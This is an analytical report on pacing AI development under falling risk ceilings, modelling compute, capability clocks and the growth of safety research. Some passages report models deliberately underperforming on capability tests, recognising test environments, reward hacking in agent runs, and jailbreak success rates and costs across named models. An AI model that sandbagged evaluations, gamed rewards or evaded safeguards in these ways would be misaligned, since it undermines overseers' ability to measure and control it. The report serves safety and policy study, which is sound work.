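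Monthly checks would find the breach soon after it happens, but even a month is long near the end of this scenario. The first tenth of the capability range takes six months to cross, and the last tenth takes about ten days. These numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments about takeoff rather than measurements. A real takeoff could be slow enough for a yearly schedule, but a regulator who ties the ceiling only to the calendar is relying on this.

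### Compute

Compute, or computing power, is easier to observe than most inputs to AI because it requires chips, data centres and electricity. Auditors could check companies' records against their hardware. The ceiling could fall each time the largest training run doubles in size, or each time the total compute ever used for training doubles. Gan uses a 2022 estimate that training compute in machine learning has been doubling roughly twice a year since the early 2010s, which is about a fourfold increase each year.

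If the ceiling halves with every doubling of training compute, it is inversely proportional to compute. How it falls over time then depends on how compute grows. Each case in the table has a first-year ceiling of 0.1 percent.

| Growth of compute | Ceiling over time | Total allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | Geometric, falls 75 percent a year | 0.13 percent |
| Doubles every two years | Geometric, falls 29 percent a year | 0.34 percent |
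| Proportional to the square of the year number | Power law with p = 2 | 0.16 percent |
| Rises by the same amount every year | Hyperbolic | Infinite |
| Stops | Constant | Infinite |

The schedule is geometric in time only while compute grows exponentially, and money, chips and electricity will presumably limit that growth eventually. Counting cumulative compute does not solve the problem, because if developers level off at a steady amount of training each year, cumulative compute grows only linearly, so the ceiling becomes hyperbolic and the total is infinite.

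How much this matters depends on when growth ends. After five years of fourfold growth, the ceiling in the example is about 0.0001 percent a year, low enough that it matters little if it stays there. If growth ends after two years, the ceiling stays at 0.00625 percent a year and adds 1 percentage point to the total every 160 years.

A cut of 75 percent a year is also far steeper than schedule A's 10 percent. To match schedule A while compute quadruples yearly, the ceiling should fall by only 5.1 percent per doubling of compute. This gentler rule makes the total more sensitive to a slowdown in compute growth. If compute doubled only every two years from the start, the annual cut would shrink to 2.6 percent and the total would rise from 1 percent to 3.8 percent.

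Better algorithms and data are a more immediate problem, because they let developers get more capability from the same compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute to match a result from 2019. Under the rule that halves the ceiling with each doubling of compute, a model of the same capability would then face a ceiling 44 times as high as the regulator had planned. A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date as smaller training runs reach the capability it was meant to catch.

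The experiments used far less compute than leading developers do, so the efficiency gain at the frontier may be different. A regulator could account for the gain by counting effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. But the regulator would have to re-estimate the gain regularly, and the companies keep their best methods secret.

Developers could also move work outside the count. The AI Futures Project warns that, under limits on research compute, a company could have an outside firm generate training data with AI and send it back, or stockpile such data before a pause begins. Even with an accurate compute count, the ceiling would fall slowly in Gan's scenario. Compute doubles only three times during takeoff, at months 6, 12 and 18, so the ceiling is not cut between months 12 and 18. Research speed meanwhile rises 28-fold.

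### Capability milestones

A capability clock ties the ceiling to what AI systems can do, which is closer to the source of the danger than years or compute. One candidate is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this ability have gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

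If the ceiling halved every 7 points, cuts would come every six months at the faster rate and every fourteen months at the slower one. Starting from 0.1 percent a year, the ceilings would add up to 0.1 percent and 0.23 percent respectively. Faster progress therefore tightens this kind of ceiling automatically.

Seven points is also close to the smallest difference the index can reliably detect. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is as wide as five and a half months of progress, so a company and a regulator could each defend a different date for the same milestone. The choice of tasks also affects the results. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Epoch's index with one that Anthropic uses. His best guess is that they differ because Anthropic's contains more coding and long multi-step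 tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely, since coding and long multi-step tasks matter more for AI that improves AI.

Another option is to lower the ceiling each time the length of task that AI can complete doubles. METR's time horizon measures this length by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Todd, many people expect the time horizon eventually to grow faster than exponentially, because a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. The ceiling would then fall at ever shorter intervals. The measure is less precise than a length in hours suggests. METR's *Notes*, a collection of its shorter research, includes an analysis of how modelling choices affect the estimates. It also reports that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written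 changes that passed one coding benchmark's automatic tests.

This kind of clock gives companies a reason to make their models look weak. Companies also want to advertise high scores for their public models, which counters that incentive, but this does little for models they use only internally. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to see test results for internal models. It suggests an index like the ECI, with some private benchmarks and more weight on automating AI research. It thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training a model further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI auditors check the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

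That may be getting harder. In November 2026, METR published a study in which AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because an environment looked fake. A model that can do this could underperform only on capability tests.

A regulator also has to decide whose capability determines the ceiling. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's scores on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that a similar change at Anthropic came only in late 2025. If the ceiling depends on the industry's best model, one company's breakthrough lowers it for companies that have not advanced. If each company's ceiling depends on its own models, a company that is behind may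 run riskier systems than the leader for the same number of years.

### Pretraining loss as a milestone

The leading companies have recently discussed a different measure, pretraining loss (or log-perplexity), which is a model's average error in predicting unseen text after the first stage of training. Lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and proposed the measure as a common basis for safety standards. Under the proposal, as Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

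If the ceiling is tied to capability, the cuts can suddenly start coming much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on models since 2022. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the ceiling halved with every 0.02 of improvement, cuts would have come every eleven months before the break and every six to seven weeks after it. A model at about 0.76 produced OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the company expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

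The new rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Other measures do not show the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ECI stayed on trend, and that METR researchers hypothesise that models differ in how well they use additional output. Two reasonable capability clocks would therefore have given different answers about whether the ceiling needed to fall much faster in 2026.

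Loss has also understated progress. Mowshowitz points out that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 153. Most of the gain came from later training stages, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, so a ceiling tied to loss would hardly have moved. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) relays Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Mowshowitz adds that differences in training data and in how models split text into pieces make loss scores hard to compare across companies.

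Still, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers loss a much better guide for pacing than compute, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Efficiency gains in pretraining show up in the loss but not in a count of chips and hours.

### Combining the clocks

The simplest combination applies the stricter of a yearly limit and a milestone limit. For example, schedule A could be the yearly limit, and the milestone limit could start at 0.1 percent a year and halve at every milestone. If developers reach four milestones in the first two years, the milestone limit in year 3 is 0.00625 percent, below A's 0.081 percent. If progress then stops, the milestone limit stays at 0.00625 percent, and schedule A becomes stricter from year 28. The total can never exceed A's 1 percent, whatever the pace of progress.

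A stepwise version halves the ceiling at each milestone or five years after the last cut, whichever comes first. No block can last longer than five years, so by the stepwise formula the total is at most that of schedule C, again 1 percent. The five-year limit also reduces the benefit of gaming the capability tests, because a company that hides a milestone can delay a cut only until the five years are up. However, rapid progress can require several halvings within months, and safety research may not keep up.

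Both designs limit hazard per year, so they restrict step risk only by limiting how fast companies may advance. A regulator could instead set separate allowances, such as 0.5 percent for running models, divided among the years, and 0.5 percent for advances, divided among the milestones. Assessors would have to separate the two kinds of risk, which may be hard when a company trains a new model while running the old one. Gan's scenario assumes that each makes up half of the hazard at full speed. Companies would also have a reason to assign risk to whichever allowance they had not used up.

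Counting all risk between two milestones against a single allowance avoids this problem but gives the company an incentive to advance to the next milestone. An allowance of 0.05 percent lasts five years at a hazard of 0.01 percent a year. When it runs out, the company can make its systems much safer, withdraw them, or reach the next milestone and receive a new allowance. A yearly limit on the same risk weakens this incentive, because reaching a milestone does not raise the limit.

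Unlike all of these, the common limits that Kaplan describes hold capability back until safety reaches a set standard. If companies obey the limits and measure capability and safety correctly, fast progress cannot push capability past what the standard allows. But the wait may be long, and state risk keeps adding up while companies run the models they already have, so this design also needs a falling yearly limit.

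## How fast safety must improve to stay under a falling ceiling

Developers stay under a ceiling by reducing the hazard their systems would otherwise pose. If those systems become more capable every year, developers have to offset the added danger as well as meet the falling limit, and offsetting the danger is usually the much larger task.

### The required growth of protection

The unprotected hazard, U, is the hazard a system would pose at a given capability without any safety work. The protection factor, P, is the number by which safety work divides it:

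hazard = U/P

To keep the hazard under a ceiling c, P must be at least U/c. So P has to double whenever U doubles, and also whenever c halves. For continuous growth rates, the requirement is a sum:

growth rate of P ≥ growth rate of U + rate at which c falls

Over a whole year, the factors multiply instead. If U quadruples and the ceiling falls by 10 percent, P has to grow by a factor of 4/0.9, or about 4.4.

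The table applies this to schedules A (geometric), B (power law) and C (stepwise), assuming that U quadruples every year. Training compute has grown about that fast, but nobody has measured how unprotected hazard grows, so the assumption is only illustrative. The last column is the logarithm of 4 divided by the logarithm of the required growth, which gives the share of the required growth that is due to growing capability.

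| Ceiling | Fall in the ceiling | Required growth of protection | Share due to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | 4-fold | 100% |
| A, every year | 10% | 4.4-fold | 93% |
| B, year 1 to 2 | 75% | 16-fold | 50% |
| B, year 10 to 11 | 17% | 4.8-fold | 88% |
| B, year 50 to 51 | 3.9% | 4.2-fold | 97% |
| C, ordinary year | None | 4-fold | 100% |
| C, year with a step | 50% | 8-fold | 67% |

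Under a constant ceiling, protection would have to double every 6 months. Under Schedule A, it would have to double every 5.6 months, growing about 3 million-fold over ten years. Growing capability accounts for a factor of a million of that growth, and the falling ceiling for a factor of 2.9. The two factors would be equal under A only if unprotected hazard grew by 11 percent a year.

The main exception is the start of schedule B, where the ceiling falls as fast as the danger grows. Schedule C also has hard years, but developers know in advance when they will come. If they spread the work evenly over each five-year block, protection has to grow about 4.6-fold a year.

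A company that starts well under the ceiling can, for a while, improve its protection more slowly than the formula requires. If its hazard starts at a tenth of schedule A's ceiling and its protection only triples each year, it reaches the ceiling after almost six years. From then on, the formula limits how fast capability can grow. If protection can only double each year, unprotected hazard can grow by at most 80 percent a year under schedule A, so developers have to advance more slowly or keep their most dangerous systems out of use. Even if capability stops growing, protection under schedule A has to improve by 11 percent a year.

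### When protection outgrows danger and still loses

Protection has to grow faster than the danger by a sufficient margin. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's power-law example, where the danger grows as (1 + t)^k and protection as (1 + t)², long-run survival is possible only if k is below 1, even though protection grows faster than the danger for any k below 2. More generally, if protection grows as (1 + t)^m, m has to exceed k by more than 1.

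The total rises steeply as k approaches 1. For a hazard that starts at 0.1 percent a year, the total is 0.1/(1 − k) percent. That gives 0.2 percent for k = 0.5, 1 percent for k = 0.9 (the same total as schedules A, B and C) and 10 percent for k = 0.99. When k is near 1, a regulator would need to know it more precisely than to the nearest tenth to tell whether a path is safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the example as an exception to their argument that faster technological progress usually lowers total risk. Here safety improves independently of technology, so speeding up technology alone, with k rising from below 1 to above 1, reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. If safety sped up equally, the total risk would fall. The effect of faster AI progress therefore depends on whether safety work speeds up with it.

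Exponential growth in the unprotected hazard is much harder to offset. If the hazard quadruples every year, protection that grows as any fixed power of time eventually falls behind.

### Where protection comes from in Gan's model

In Gan's model of AI regulation, how fast protection grows depends on how a company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does.

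Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at its end. Capability research speeds up with the square root of the compute devoted to it. It also speeds up as models improve, so with the same compute, research is ten times as fast at F = 1 as at F = 0.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of every later model:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the unprotected state hazard at capability F, and k(F)·Ḟ is the unprotected step hazard, where Ḟ is the speed of advance. The function k(F) is unrelated to the exponent k above. The protection factor is e^S, so adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

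Knowledge grows at a monthly rate of

a × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05))

where s is the share of compute in safety research and a is its productivity. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns from studying the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns. Moving all compute into safety research multiplies the safety share by 20 but speeds up learning only 2.74 times.

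The productivity of safety research, a, is the central unknown. Gan estimates it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a risk limit would cut the chance of AI takeover from 75 to 40 percent. Gan models that limit as a 12-month pause at the start and solves for the productivity that would give the pause this effect. The result is a = 1, meaning that a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. This estimate rests on a forecasting group's opinion, and no experiment supports it.

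The learning formula can be used to convert the growth rates in the earlier table into shares of compute, which Gan does not do. At the fitted productivity, protection grows 2.8-fold a year if safety gets the usual 5 percent of compute, and 17-fold if it gets all of it.

| Case, with unprotected hazard quadrupling yearly | Growth of protection | Share of compute for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ceiling, or C in an ordinary year | 4-fold | 14% |
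| A | 4.4-fold | 18% |
| B, year 10 to 11 | 4.8-fold | 21% |
| C, year with a step | 8-fold | 46% |
| B, year 1 to 2 | 16-fold | 95% |

On these assumptions, developers would have to devote about 4 percentage points more of their compute to safety under schedule A than under a constant ceiling. Schedule B's first cut would leave them almost no compute for customers or capability research that year.

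Gan's scenario is far more demanding than a quadrupling. At full speed, the unprotected state hazard rises 1,200-fold in 18 months, from 0.00235 to 2.82 a month, while protection grows 4.7-fold.

### The minimum time for safety research

Gan uses the model to ask whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a limit on delay. Each capability milestone can be delayed by at most 12 months, so the last one must arrive by month 30.

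A company can reduce step hazard by advancing very slowly, but it cannot avoid the state hazard of its final model. Without protection, that state hazard is 2.82 a month, about 57 times Gan's ceiling of 0.0492, so safety research has to halve it 5.84 times to reach the ceiling.

At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.94 months if all compute goes to safety research, so the required halvings take at least 17.2 months. Slowing down, pausing or reordering research cannot shorten this, because the company needs the same knowledge in every case and cannot produce it any faster.

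The minimum time is inversely proportional to productivity. At half the fitted productivity, it is 34.4 months, which is more than the 30 available. The company can keep both promises only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. This threshold is optimistic because it assumes that all the company's compute goes to safety research, which would leave none for developing the final model.

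These results change little under some other assumptions. The minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to 0.50 if the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18. It stays at 0.57 if the full-speed probability of catastrophe is 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, to 0.0018 a month in the 5 percent case. With a full-speed probability of 25 percent and the original ceiling, the final model would need only about 3.6 halvings, or 10.5 months. A ceiling is harder to meet the further it lies below the unprotected hazard, and estimates of that hazard vary widely.

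### Learning before developing

A company can come close to the minimum by doing safety research first. In Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy, the company halts capability research for 12 months and puts all its compute into safety. Then it follows the original 18-month development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can repeat the path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, leaving the rest for more safety research.

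If the company puts all this spare compute into safety, it keeps both promises under the policy at any productivity above 0.69, which is 21 percent above the theoretical minimum. Most of the gap comes from step hazard, because the company develops at full pace and so needs one more halving than the minimum includes.

Customers bear most of the cost because they receive no services until month 30. Gan estimates that this delay reduces the value of five years of services by 13 percent. The table compares this version with two cheaper ones.

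| Use of compute after the learning phase | Learning phase | Lowest productivity that works | Five-year services lost | Risk at fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spare compute to safety | 12 months | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| Usual 5 percent to safety | 12 months | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |
| Cheapest mix that works at fitted productivity | 7.5 months | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% |

At the fitted productivity, the middle policy exceeds the ceiling, although its total risk is close to that of the mix that reduces customer services least. That mix puts 40 percent of compute into safety during development and leaves 39 percent for customers. A regulator could choose it only with good evidence that productivity is at least the fitted value. Without that evidence, customers lose three times as much service over five years for the same guarantee. With a 36-month takeoff, if all spare compute goes to safety,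 customers lose 43 percent of five-year services because they wait four years.

A more modest approach takes compute only from customers and lets capability advance on its original dates. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent if customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services at the takeoff's average level. The company should do most of the extra safety work early, since knowledge gained early protects more of the later development. The reduction is large relative to the services lost, but it only halves the cumulative hazard.

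Taking compute from capability research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it delays better models. Gan finds that this sacrifices less than taking compute from customers if customers would receive less than about 64 percent of compute once development is complete. Otherwise the compute should come from customers, because each month of delay postpones a large expansion of their services.

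### A lower ceiling and a longer danger

Gan's ceiling is constant, and the main scenario includes hazard only until the takeoff ends. The calculations below extend Gan's equations to a permanent, declining ceiling. They rely on the scenario's judgments and are only illustrations.

Each further halving of the ceiling adds 2.9 months to the minimum time and about 0.1 to the minimum productivity. If the ceiling falls to 0.0246 a month by the end of development, the company needs at least 20.1 months of safety research and a productivity of at least 0.67. At the fitted productivity, 30 months spent only on safety research would halve the risk about ten times, so no policy could keep the final model's risk below 0.0024 a month within the time limit.

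If the ceiling falls by 10 percent a year, as in schedule A, the company needs only about one more month of learning by month 30. Schedule A's starting level is much harder to meet, because 0.1 percent a year is about 590 times stricter than 0.0492 a month. Bringing the final model down to that level takes 15 halvings, or 44 months with all compute in safety research. If capability then stays the same, the usual safety research achieves each year's 10 percent cut in under six weeks. That pace depends on Gan's assumption that safety research never runs into diminishing returns as knowledge accumulates.

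The danger may continue after the takeoff. Under the optimal learn-then-replay policy, the hazard reaches the ceiling of 0.0492 a month at the last milestone. Half of that is step hazard, which stops when development stops. If the other half continues, it starts at 0.0246 a month and falls 8.3 percent a month at the usual rate of safety research. Dividing 0.0246 by the monthly learning rate of 0.086 gives a further cumulative hazard of 0.29, or a 25 percent probability of catastrophe. Including the 8 percent during takeoff, the total is about 31 percent.

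Putting all spare compute into safety would leave a hazard of only about 0.003 a month at the end of takeoff, which adds 3.4 percent risk afterwards. To keep that later risk to 1 percent, the hazard would have to be about 0.0009 a month when takeoff ends. Getting there from 0.0246 would take another 14 months of the fastest learning. So a ceiling that looks adequate during takeoff may leave most of the risk for later.

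Gan also tests pacing rules when danger continues after takeoff, though with a constant ceiling. When each rule may delay development by 12 months, the ceiling cuts the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in the main scenario. If the final model's state hazard continues after takeoff, the ceiling cuts that probability by 52 percentage points, because knowledge gained late in development then reduces risk throughout the period that follows.

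A constant ceiling can also raise the total risk if safety research is weak. Suppose the productivity of safety research is half the fitted value, and the unprotected hazards are adjusted to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent. The ceiling then delays development by 25 months and raises the risk to 82 percent, because the company spends much longer with dangerous models. If the hazards instead keep their original values, the ceiling lowers the risk from 94 percent at full speed to 88 percent. But if safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to a smaller share of compute always raises the risk in this model.

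If companies comply, a ceiling with a small finite total rules out this outcome, because extra months cannot add more risk than the total allows. But weak research may make compliance impossible. When the state hazard alone exceeds the ceiling, the company has to withdraw the model, because halting development would not bring the risk below the ceiling.

### Better research methods and lost knowledge

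Safety research may become more productive as AI improves, because stronger models can do more of the work and give researchers more realistic systems to study. Gan cites the argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. But some knowledge may become obsolete, since a monitoring method that works on one generation of models might fail on the next.

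Losing knowledge can greatly reduce protection. In one version of Gan's model, half of the knowledge carries over from the start of the takeoff to the end. Since the protection factor is e^S, halving S cuts it from 57 to its square root, about 7.6. Under this assumption, the learn-then-replay policy with all spare compute requires a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69, so it fails at the fitted value. In the required-rate formula, developers have to replace lost protection before any of their work counts as growth.

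Learn-then-replay benefits only partly from rising productivity, because it does so much of its research early, on the weakest models. If productivity triples over the takeoff, the policy still needs a starting productivity of 0.64. The theoretical minimum falls to 0.22, but that assumes the company could work at the highest productivity from the beginning. Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work at starting productivities between 0.22 and 0.64.

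To see whether a company should wait for better models before pausing, Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause that moves compute from capability work to safety work. If productivity is constant and knowledge lasts, it is best to start immediately, and the pause cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Starting immediately is still best if only productivity triples. If productivity triples and half of the knowledge also fades, the best start is month 9.2, and waiting until then increases the risk reduction from 45 to 48 percentage points.

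In the version with both changes, no 12-month pause keeps the hazard under the ceiling of 0.0492 a month, whenever it starts. Even an immediate pause would need to last 35.5 months. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge, and later ones begin after the hazard has passed the ceiling. A declining ceiling with high early limits would let companies wait longer, but waiting would leave them less time to reach the lower limits that follow.

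### Competition between developers

The required-rate formula takes the growth of unprotected hazard as given, but competition affects that growth. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that have the same technology and each choose how much compute to use for capability research. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of commercial leadership. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' prospects, but each considers only its own losses, about a third of the total.

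A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. The race therefore takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk, while development under the joint rule takes 69 months and carries a 6 percent risk. Gan set the strength of commercial competition so that the race would match the AI Futures Project's figure of 18 months, so the model does not independently predict how fast companies race.

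Competition also cancels part of any improvement in safety. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept their original speed. But they respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the higher productivities that Gan tests, this response cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. P and U are therefore linked, and a regulator who counts on a certain improvement in safety research should expect capability to speed up in response. A ceiling stops this response only in companies that have reached it, since those below it can still develop faster as safety improves.

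Restraint by one company reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of AI development. In Gan's model, the accord can reduce risk through better safety work, but it does not slow the race.

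*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result about safety progress. In its model of two firms, a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and the further the more advanced firm exceeds it, the greater the hazard to both. Racing is the only equilibrium when the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' running profits are low, pacing is the only equilibrium when they are high, and either can happen in between. Faster safety progress therefore supports restraint in this model, whereas in Gan's it partly encourages speed. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, so a ceiling may depend on regulators seeing companies' internal models.

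Competition between countries determines how much time there is for safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. Even so, a ceiling that binds only the leader raises global risk in the model while lowering the leader's own risk, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

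If both countries pause, they can take longer than 12 months, but they can't take unlimited time. Their compute keeps growing, so a follower that secretly resumed development would need only 8.6 months to catch up after a one-year pause, and 5.7 months after a two-year pause. With illustrative values for monitoring costs and national interests, Gan finds that an agreement can last 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

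Under the minimum-time bound, an agreed pause of 18.9 months would lower the minimum productivity for the 0.0492 ceiling from 0.57 to 0.47 of the fitted value, and a pause of 31.8 months would lower it to 0.35. With the longer pause, the final model could in principle also meet schedule A's starting level of 0.1 percent a year if productivity were at least 0.89 of the fitted value. With a 12-month delay, it would need a productivity of about 1.5 times the fitted value.

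## What measurements show about the pace of safety improvement

If unprotected hazard quadruples every year, schedule A requires protection to grow 4.4-fold a year. Nobody can say whether safety work improves protection that fast, because nobody has measured the catastrophic hazard of an AI system. Researchers measure other things, such as how long experts need to defeat a model's safeguards, how often a model cheats in tests, and how much a new training method reduces a known failure.

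These proxies measure only how often a type of failure happens. The hazard from that type of failure is its rate multiplied by the chance that a single failure leads to catastrophe. That chance rises with capability, since an agent that ignores its instructions can do more damage if it is better at hacking. If the failure rate falls by a factor of f in a year and the chance of catastrophe per failure rises by a factor of g, the hazard is multiplied by g/f. Halving the failure rate therefore reduces the hazard only if the chance of catastrophe per failure less than doubles.

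### Fifty years of airline safety

Commercial aviation directly counts the deaths that its safety work is meant to prevent. Barnett and Reig Torres (2024), in *Airline safety*, calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight, worldwide, was 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Between the midpoints of the two periods, the risk fell 39-fold in about 47 years, or 7.4 percent a year. The decline has hardly slowed. The risk was 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–2017, and it fell by 7.1 percent a year between that period and 2018–2022.

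This is slower than schedule A, which would require a 149-fold fall over the same time. A ceiling that started at 0.1 percent and fell at the aviation rate would still add up to a finite total of about 1.35 percent. But the aviation figure is a risk per boarding, while an AI ceiling limits the hazard for a whole year. Airlines carry many times more passengers than they did in the 1970s, so yearly deaths have fallen much less than the risk per boarding.

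Aviation also had an easier task. An airliner does much the same job as it did fifty years ago, so engineers did not have to offset a danger that quadrupled every year. They could also investigate each crash and correct its causes. AI developers can learn this way from small failures, but not from an irreversible catastrophe.

### Safeguards against misuse

The largest measured improvement in AI safety is in resistance to jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to give help its developer meant to block. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this improvement in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025. AISI's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. The time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours according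 to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

With unprotected hazard quadrupling yearly, schedule A requires protection to grow 2.1-fold in six months. A 40-fold gain in the effort an attack takes is far more than that, and repeating it would give a 1,600-fold gain in a year, but two models are too few to establish a trend. UK AISI found that the effort was rising only for certain models and categories of request, and it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Several hours of expert work would also do little to stop a determined group. Hazard would fall 40-fold only if it were inversely proportional to the effort an attack takes, and no evidence shows that it is.

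An attacker can also choose the weakest model available. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

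Suppose four models contribute equally to the misuse hazard, and two of them become 40 times harder to misuse. If the hazard from those two falls in proportion, the total falls by only 49 percent, and by less if attackers switch to the other two. The protection factor for misuse therefore depends heavily on the slowest developers. They could catch up quickly because, according to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. Catching up would greatly reduce the hazard once, but companies could not repeat that reduction every year.

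The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has newer figures. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The tracker reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds and the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task (reward hacking). The table gives its results for three models from November 2026. The fourth column is calculated from the third, assuming that attempts succeed or fail independently.

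| Model | Chemical misuse, one attempt | Biological misuse, one attempt | Biological misuse, 100 attempts | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 95% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 97% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 99.8% | 8.0% |

Attempts at biological misuse succeed less than half as often with GPT-6.2 Astra as with Gemini 4 Neon, but this makes little difference against an attacker who tries a hundred times. Halving the success rate per attempt halves the hazard only if attackers make few attempts, for example because the company notices them and closes their accounts.

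Differences between models can also be mistaken for progress over time. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, attacks succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4 percent against the least resistant. This 38-fold difference between models available in the same month is almost as large as the gain AISI found over six months.

Safeguards do not improve with every new version of a model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. In one set of tests, it switched off the separate filters for biological content to see whether the model itself would refuse to help someone evade screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version rarely refused, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such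 request. With the full safeguards on, all versions had refused throughout. A series based only on released models would miss the early version's weaker refusals.

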